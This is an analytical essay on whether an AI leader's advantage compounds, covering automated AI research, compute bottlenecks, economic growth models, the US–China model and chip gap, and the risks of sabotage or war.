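Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, which gives a ceiling of about 30. The ceiling would be 4 at −0.5 and 2 at −1. Sceptics and believers who agree on the formula can therefore still disagree completely about what will happen. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate how well researchers can replace chips from changes in their relative price, but Cunningham and colleagues regard the findings as inconclusive.

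Chips are only one possible bottleneck. If training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing, an AI that nearly eliminates the computing needed for one can at most double training efficiency. Progress jumps, then stalls until AI can speed up the other step too. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced code so quickly that human review became the constraint.

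A shortage of chips weakens the loop, but it also makes a lead in chips harder for a rival country to copy. The rival can steal an algorithm quickly, but it would still lack the leader's data centres. If computing power for experiments is the bottleneck, a country with a tenth as much of it will run far fewer experiments, whatever it has stolen. If computing power is not the bottleneck, a head start of a few months could become enormous, but a single theft might wipe out much of it.

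### How much research AI was doing in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

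Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have since spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between August and October, studying whether this makes the company faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast.

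Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. Claude could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without help. This suggests that a developer can work much faster long before it automates its research, so a leader might start to pull away years before anybody announces an intelligence explosion.

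People at AI companies often confuse productivity with progress. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically reported that AI tools made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's employees reported about a fourfold gain in productivity, and the company estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough to double the pace. METR's result favours Redwood's guess, unless the productivity of Anthropic's staff rose tenfold between spring and autumn.

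Good judgement about experiments could also make up for a shortage of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. In each task, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. This second AI was the same for every participant. Twenty-four human experts did the same job, at least two per task, and *TasteVal* compared each model with the best of them. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, although the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

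Progress in TasteVal is much less dramatic if we ignore how much computing a model used. The best models' final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mostly improved by reaching good answers sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. The human experts produced none either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they retested fell by about half. Real research seldom comes with a reliable score, so TasteVal probably overstates how good the models are at research, though not necessarily how fast they are improving.

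Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop of AI improving AI research can already sustain itself. They calculate that, for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so it currently raises research effort by about 50 percent. If the return to research is 1, each doubling of efficiency would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself.

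By this estimate, AI is speeding up research, but the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, however, effort needs to rise by only about 40 percent with each doubling, and the loop has already passed the threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn also count the benefit of better-chosen experiments, and find that a fully automated laboratory would pass the threshold under most plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it would pass under only the more favourable half of those assumptions, and it would not pass at all if experiments also take more than about 30 percent of spending.

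The feedback loop in automated AI research was clearly getting stronger during 2026, but it probably could not yet sustain itself. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. An American official deciding whether to put off an offer until 2028 has good reason to expect faster progress by then, but no good way to estimate how much faster.

### How a larger economy could outgrow a smaller one

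The economic route is slower and doesn't depend on laboratory secrets. Tom Davidson describes it in his 2025 Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* He starts with recent history, in which growth has been roughly exponential and output has doubled about every 30 years. If two countries grow by the same percentage every year, one that starts 1.5 times as large as the other will still be 1.5 times as large after a century.

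Davidson thinks that AI able to do all mental and physical work would change this. A country could then spend its output on robots and AI workers, which would produce more output, which would pay for more of them. The growth rate would rise with the size of the economy. He models this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Under the formula, the growth rate at any moment is k times current output. With k = 0.05, an economy of size 3 starts out growing at 15 percent a year and an economy of size 2 at 10 percent.

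The last column of the next table applies the earlier toy example to these two economies, with output as the measure of power.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio | Highest yearly risk at which one more year pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.25 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | n/a |

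(There is no figure for year 6 because the leader's output becomes infinite two thirds of the way through the following year. Davidson does not expect that, of course. He thinks that output might eventually double in a matter of weeks.)

When the ratio doubled every year, the case for waiting got weaker with time, but here it gets stronger. With a yearly risk of 5 percent, a leader that offers a deal now gets 60 percent of the total. It can expect only 58 percent if it waits one year, but 63 percent if it waits six. Offering in any of the years between is worse than offering now. A government that looks only one year ahead would therefore make the offer immediately, while one that plans using Davidson's curve would wait until year 6.

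Most economists don't expect anything like this curve and, as Davidson acknowledges, doubt that even AI with general human abilities would speed up growth much. The evidence so far supports them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Davidson could fairly answer that his argument concerns machines that can replace workers entirely, which nobody surveyed had used.

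AI research could also accelerate while the economy does not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the narrow abilities that improve algorithms and the broad ones that raise economic output. Developers can check quickly whether a new algorithm works, so AI may get very good at finding them without becoming much better at running a hospital or building a port. The leader's advantage in AI would then grow while its share of the world economy stayed the same.

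### Trade, supply chains and the fear of being next

Davidson considers four objections to his argument and largely rejects three of them. The first is trade, which is why a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces well under half, but Davidson points out that it and its allies together already produce more than half. The leader in a win-first plan is usually this coalition, so it meets Davidson's threshold from the start, provided it holds together.

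Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Chipmaking, for instance, depends on steps carried out in many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, but a country that had more than half of world output before would still have more than half. If output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. This reply works only if every country loses the same share of its output. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of it and the rest of the world lost nothing, the leader's share would drop to a third. Davidson's other suggestion, to cut trade gradually, is more convincing.

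The last of the three is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. Imagine 100 people with equal wealth, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who sees this coming might refuse to join the original bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and that if the leader is a single country, its government could stop half the economy from breaking away. The second answer is sound, but it doesn't apply to a coalition, which has no common government. A coalition of democracies would have to rely on its ideology, and Canada or Germany might reasonably wonder how much that would protect them.

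Davidson also suggests that the allies could use AI to make binding promises never to split. If that is possible, the leader could presumably use the same technology to make a binding promise to its rival. That would largely solve the problem of time inconsistency, which is much of the reason to doubt that the leader will keep its word.

### Copying

Davidson finds the objection about diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others, fairly convincing. The leader has to invent new technology, while everyone behind it can copy, which is easier. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. AI has spread in the same way. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. Anyone who buys access to a model can use it for distillation, and anyone who buys a robot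 can take it apart.

To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from selling much of what they make. Each company would want to sell abroad, because a competitor would take the business if it held back. Davidson also expects most of the physical work to happen abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might design a better robot, but a German company might well build it in Germany, and the next generation of robots would start out there too. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks such an effort would most likely come from an American-led coalition that extends today's export controls on chips, or from a small group that seizes power.

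If the leader blocked the spread of its technology, its companies would lose foreign sales, so its output would grow more slowly even as its share of world output rose. A leader that mainly wants to be rich will let its technology spread, and its lead will grow slowly or shrink. Only a leader that cares about its relative position will accept those losses, and it is also the leader least likely to give up that position in a deal.

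Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author on the AI 2027 scenario, thinks that Davidson overrates copying, because people reverse-engineer foreign products at human speed. Suppose this takes them a year. While technology advances at its normal pace, they stay a year behind. If the leader's AI advances technology 100 times faster, their finished copy is behind by what would normally be a century of progress. Kokotajlo also thinks spying would get harder, because AI systems would do the secret work and no human employee would know enough to be worth recruiting.

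Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too. He argued that if AI makes inventing a machine 100 times faster, it should speed up copying a machine they can examine by at least as much. Kokotajlo had been picturing a leader with superintelligence and a rival with none, and he accepted that copying would speed up if both had similar AI. Davidson accepted that if software improved explosively, a rival only six months behind might have AI too weak to copy anything in time.

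Their main remaining disagreement is about factories. Davidson expects the rival's AI to catch up once the leader runs out of software improvements, with years of industrial growth still to come, while Kokotajlo expects the leader's robots to be multiplying by then. In his essay, Davidson estimates that after human-level AI arrives, physical capital such as factories and robots will double about once a year. At that speed, a six-month head start gives the leader 1.4 times as many factories as an otherwise equal rival. If factories doubled every month, the leader would have 64 times as many. Nobody has built a factory that builds factories, so there is very little evidence to settle this.

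A leader that got far ahead might stay ahead even if other countries later copied its technology. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, and Davidson suggests that the dominant country could claim resources in space in proportion to its share of world output. If it produced 90 percent of output when it made the claim, it would keep 90 percent of those resources even after everyone else had the same technology. This is very speculative, but a leader that believed it would have little reason to fear losing its lead, and so little reason to give it up for a deal.

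### When both sides speed up

In the example with starting outputs of 3 and 2, the ratio between the two economies quadruples in six years, but the lag stays constant, as in the Tour de France comparison. The rival reaches every level of output three years and four months after the leader.

The lag also grows only if the leader speeds up more than the rival would at the same size. If the rival gets less growth from each unit of output, with a *k* of 0.04 instead of 0.05, its lag increases from 3.3 years at the start to 5.7 years by the time its output reaches 30. The same distinction applies to AI capability.

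| What happens | Lead in months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides grow at the same steady rate | Constant | Constant |
| Both sides speed up along the same curve | Constant | Grows |
| The leader speeds up more than the rival does | Grows | Grows |
| Copying speeds up as fast as invention | Shrinks | Constant |

The leader's lead compounds in both columns only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. Its share of world output also grows only if the acceleration reaches the wider economy. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research therefore does not by itself show that the leader is pulling away. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. It attributed this to reasoning models, which Chinese developers soon built as well.

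Some advantages belong to the leader alone. Its developers can use their best models for research months before they release them, and a leader with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Higher revenue also buys the next round of chips. But once American companies sell a model, a customer can use it as a research assistant to catch up.

METR's figures show how difficult it is to tell a general acceleration in AI progress from one company's. When its analysts included models from other developers, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. Anthropic may be accelerating more than its competitors, but METR offers two other explanations: its data may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR's team couldn't settle this even with eleven weeks of inside access, so intelligence agencies will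 struggle to tell whether one country is accelerating more than another.

If both sides speed up along the same curve, the leader's advantage grows every year as a ratio but not in months. The leader may focus on the ratio and expect better terms if it waits, while the rival may focus on the months and see no reason to offer better terms.

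## Whether the American lead over China is growing

American models have stayed about seven months ahead of Chinese ones since 2023. That lead has not yet widened, even though the American advantage in new AI chips has become enormous and is still increasing. A president who puts off offering a deal is partly betting that the advantage in chips will eventually increase the lead in models.

### The lag between models

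Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

The gap at any moment depends a lot on who has just released a model. In July 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145 on the index, only 2 points behind xAI's Grok 4, released two weeks earlier. By December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154, while DeepSeek's newest model scored 145, the same as Qwen3. Looking at only one of those months could make China seem to have nearly caught up or to be falling far behind.

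CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

so that a model solves half of the tasks that exactly match its ability. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. The eight-month lag that CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 means that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

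In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. How far it appears to trail depends largely on the choice of tests. In three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train on published tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private test is better evidence.

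CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, in December 2025. But it scored 42 percent on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80 percent. Its gains over V4 Pro were mainly in cybersecurity.

In that field the lag did shrink, at least for a while. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that the best two, both Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. On general ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed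 models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models were 4 months behind, up slightly from 3 in an October 2025 analysis.

| Period | Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–10 | AISI, quoted by Clark |
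| October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 | Edwards and Emberson |
| January–May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 | Edwards and Emberson |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 | CAISI |
| Mid-2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 | AISI, quoted by Clark |
| October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 | Mantell and Stewart |

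These figures show no clear trend. They also leave out some of the strongest models on both sides. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Chinese laboratories have begun to withhold their best models from release.

Even a single model can look level with the American frontier or far behind it. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the building of the visible part of websites and apps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) noted that Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that combines several benchmarks into one score, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world.

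The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published a week after the release. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a test of 41 software flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. By mid-November, American models held the top three places in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

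Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which is a misleading way to track the trend. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gave it as 2.7 percent in April, citing Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence, which had measured 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new record low of about 3 percent. A gap of 6 percent in June can't be a record low if the gap was 2.7 percent in April, so these figures must come from different tests. Percentage gaps also shrink on any test where both sides approach full marks.

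Each month of lag probably means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 index points a year since September 2024, while other models have gained 6. Seven months of progress comes to about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

### Computing power

Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Epoch AI reaches a similar figure for 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, Epoch AI converts both totals into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. That gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, or just under 4 percent. Within Epoch AI's range of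 uncertainty, Huawei's total is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's.

Part of that 4 percent depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years and is using up in 2026. An AI chip needs this memory beside its processor to supply it with data, and China makes very little of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory.

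Chinese memory production is growing fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia a 99-fold advantage in total computing power, which is the source of the 1 percent figure.

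The United States leads China by less in installed chips than in new production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. If China had to rely on Huawei from now on, the installed ratio would gradually approach the production ratio of 25 to one or worse.

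Individual sites show a similar gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and company documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects in *Huawei Horinger* that the site will grow from the equivalent of 81,000 H100s to 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be far below Colossus 2's capacity.

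China can nevertheless do useful work with its own chips. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that its V4.1 Flash model was already serving substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train new ones. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

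Running a finished model is much easier than training one, though. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argued that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training because the software for Chinese ones was unstable and badly documented. Anthropic, citing American officials and press reports, writes that DeepSeek trained its latest model as of May 2026 on banned American chips. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips therefore narrows the gap less than it might seem, but serving customers with them does free American chips for training.

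### Why so many more chips buy so few months

A rough calculation suggests that a lag of several months is about what we should expect. Suppose that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, which is in line with the estimates of Cunningham and colleagues. Effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. A rival that has 1/*c* of the leader's chips, but equally good algorithms, reaches each level of capability

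ln *c* / ln 9

years after the leader. With the installed ratio of about seven to one, the lag is about 11 months. With the production ratio of 25 to one, it would be 18 months, and at 100 to one, just over two years. Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead is therefore plausible if China really has to live on Huawei's output.

The observed average of seven months is shorter than 11. Some of the difference comes from skill, since Chinese developers have had to learn to get more from fewer chips. They also have several ways of using American technology.

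Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is the most disputed explanation for Chinese progress. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs for this purpose. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

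The second account seems more likely, because a company needs plenty of chips and expertise to turn copied answers into a good model. But distillation may explain some of Kimi K3's unevenness. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it could be why the model did so badly at cyber exploits. American companies restrict what their public models will do in that area, so a copier would have fewer useful answers to collect.

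Smugglers bring the chips themselves into China. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power, although the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is three quarters of what Huawei will produce in 2026. Trade records suggest that some of the chips pass through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

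Chinese companies can also rent access to chips they are not allowed to buy. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law controls the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change this, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

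Open publication spreads ideas between America and China, and among Chinese companies. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, its competitors in China can study and build on them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading developers with a changing group of dozens in China. With that many followers, one of them is likely to match each American advance.

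These channels help to explain why the lag has stayed so steady. A developer that learns from American models will progress faster or slower as those models do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, and ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A rival that depends heavily on copying might follow closely for years and still be unable to overtake the leader.

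### Adoption, electricity and factories

China has a much stronger case on measures other than model quality. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster, and Beijing has a national programme for this, called AI+. ByteDance's assistant Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report also puts China ahead in robots and in highly cited research, with 41 percent of the top papers.

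Chinese models are cheap, which helps them spread abroad. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared prices. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. A factory or government office that needs a model to read invoices may not need the best one available.

However widely their models are used, China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to an Epoch AI estimate. Their American competitors can therefore put far more money into the next generation of chips and models. The United States also had $286 billion of private AI investment, according to the Stanford figures.

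Electricity is China's best-known advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of power generation that could help China narrow the gap. Everlyn and colleagues put China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts and America's at 56, a ratio of only 2.3 to one. Earlier estimates for China differed by a factor of 15, so no reliable series shows whether the ratio is rising or falling.

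But China can use its power for AI only if it has the chips. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei couldn't meet demand at home, let alone sell abroad. China's cheap electricity makes inefficient chips less expensive to run, and it would become a much greater advantage if American data centres ran short of power before Chinese factories solved their memory problem.

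### Who benefits from which figure

Many of those who measure the gap have a stake in the result. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers those controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, argues for keeping them. On the other side, Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington relaxed the controls, and Chinese state media have an interest in showing that the controls don't work. Li (2026), in *GT Economic Investigates*, a report in the state-run *Global Times*, celebrates a domestic cluster of 100,000 chips and calls electricity Washington's weak point.

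Supporters of export controls can cite a wide gap as evidence that the controls work, and a narrow one as evidence that they have loopholes. Anthropic makes both arguments in the same paper, the first about chips and the second about models. The arguments are compatible and may well both be right, but they mean that we can't judge from the size of the gap alone whether the policy is succeeding.

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to make their models look strong. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, and the company had ranked its GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models in ability. CAISI's private tests are the best check on such claims, even though CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, because it commits to its tests before it sees the results. Epoch AI has no chips or models to sell, and its estimate of an average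 American lead of seven months is close to CAISI's figure.

### What a compounding lead would look like

The evidence on AI adoption and industry doesn't show a compounding American lead. China is ahead on some measures and the United States on others, and hardly anyone has tracked the same measure consistently over several years.

The American lead in new chips is growing, but that alone doesn't show that it compounds. It is growing largely because the United States and its allies stop China from buying advanced chipmaking machines, and Washington could reverse much of it by allowing chip exports. CFR estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. A president who expects a larger chip lead next year is therefore also predicting export policy over the next few years. Showing that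 the lead compounds would require a longer data series in which the gap grew through periods when the export rules stayed the same.

The American lead in models is steady when measured in months but is probably growing in capability. A smaller supply of chips may take a year or two to affect models, so the Chinese lag could still lengthen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would be well within the range since 2023. Convincing evidence that the lag is lengthening would be a gap of more than a year that lasted through several Chinese releases, on tests that no developer had seen.

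Export controls could also widen the American lead over China, so the best test of whether AI leads compound may be to compare American companies, which can buy the same chips. If leads compound, the leading American developer should be pulling away from the others. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch AI's index, and Google was closer to them than it had been since February.

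## What waiting costs the leader

A leader that waits for better terms next year risks losing everything before then. In the toy example, it should make its offer at once if that risk is more than one in six per year, and the risk it can tolerate shrinks as its lead grows. Nobody knows the real annual risk, but we can ask whether each danger grows with the lead and whether a government would notice it in time.

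### Sabotage and war

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and would carry out the sabotage if the threat failed. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If they are right, the leader can expect threats, and possibly sabotage, before its lead becomes decisive.

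Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think sabotage would work because advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and because most laboratories have lax security. They most want to deter the complete handover of AI research to AI. They propose escalating measures, so that a rival could signal its alarm with a mild one before doing serious damage.

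Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an assessment from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Chance that this and all earlier claims hold |
|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | 70% |
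| Chinese attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | 25% |

Delaney focuses mainly on the bottom figure, the chance that China holds the United States back. The gap between the last two rows matters more to a leader deciding whether to wait. It implies a 17 percent chance that China does real damage and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to end in war.

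A six-month delay is much less damaging than losing everything. Suppose, as in the toy example, that the leader's capability quadruples every year and the rival's doubles, so the ratio between them doubles. Delaying the leader by six months then halves the ratio. A leader at 4:1 drops to 2:1 and loses about 17 percent of its share, while one at 16:1 drops to 8:1 and loses only about 6 percent. Limited sabotage therefore hurts the leader less the further ahead it is, though escalation could make waiting much more harmful.

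There are good reasons to doubt that a war would follow. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-run nuclear arsenal, because the defender can use decoys and disconnected systems and the attacker can never rehearse the real attack. A trailing nuclear power would then be safe from conquest and have less reason to attack. The leader's AI would also give it only limited power to coerce such a rival. If Fearon is right, waiting is safer than Hendrycks thinks, but the leader also gains less from it.

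Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that China may not want to stop American AI at all. It could let the Americans pay for the pioneering work, then copy the results and try to put them to better use. An attack would only disrupt this. His argument fits the steady Chinese lag since 2023. A rival that can keep the gap from growing has little reason to risk a war, so several years without an attack are weak evidence of how it would behave once it started to fall further behind.

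Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability would be highest when leaders expect rapid change and durable advantages for whoever comes first. A leader that is waiting because it expects its lead to compound holds these beliefs, so it should not be very reassured by the low average risk.

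*The Manhattan Trap* turns this into a general objection to racing for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case they are not racing, and there is no race to win.
- It can hide the project. That looks unlikely for something so large, with its power plants, suppliers and thousands of staff.
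- Its rivals think they can still win. In that case the race is close, and the leader has no margin for safety.

The third situation is roughly where China and the United States are now, and the win-first plan aims to leave it. Aschenbrenner expects the danger to be greatest around the time he would make the offer. In Situational Awareness he writes that, at least initially, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". The trailing side would want to disable the leader's computing clusters before superintelligence could produce drone swarms or missile defences. His offer is partly meant to prevent such an attack, but it would arrive after the leader had run most of the risk. A trailing government that thought it had weeks left might also not use them to negotiate.

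The leader can try to make itself harder to attack, but *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, a rival that wanted to stop them would have only missiles left. Delaney lists the opposite measures for people who prefer mutual deterrence to an American race: build data centres far from cities and military bases, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Washington is unlikely to leave its most valuable technology exposed on purpose, so as the lead grows, attacks probably become less likely to succeed but more violent if they come. Physical targets also multiply, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries as AI infrastructure expands.

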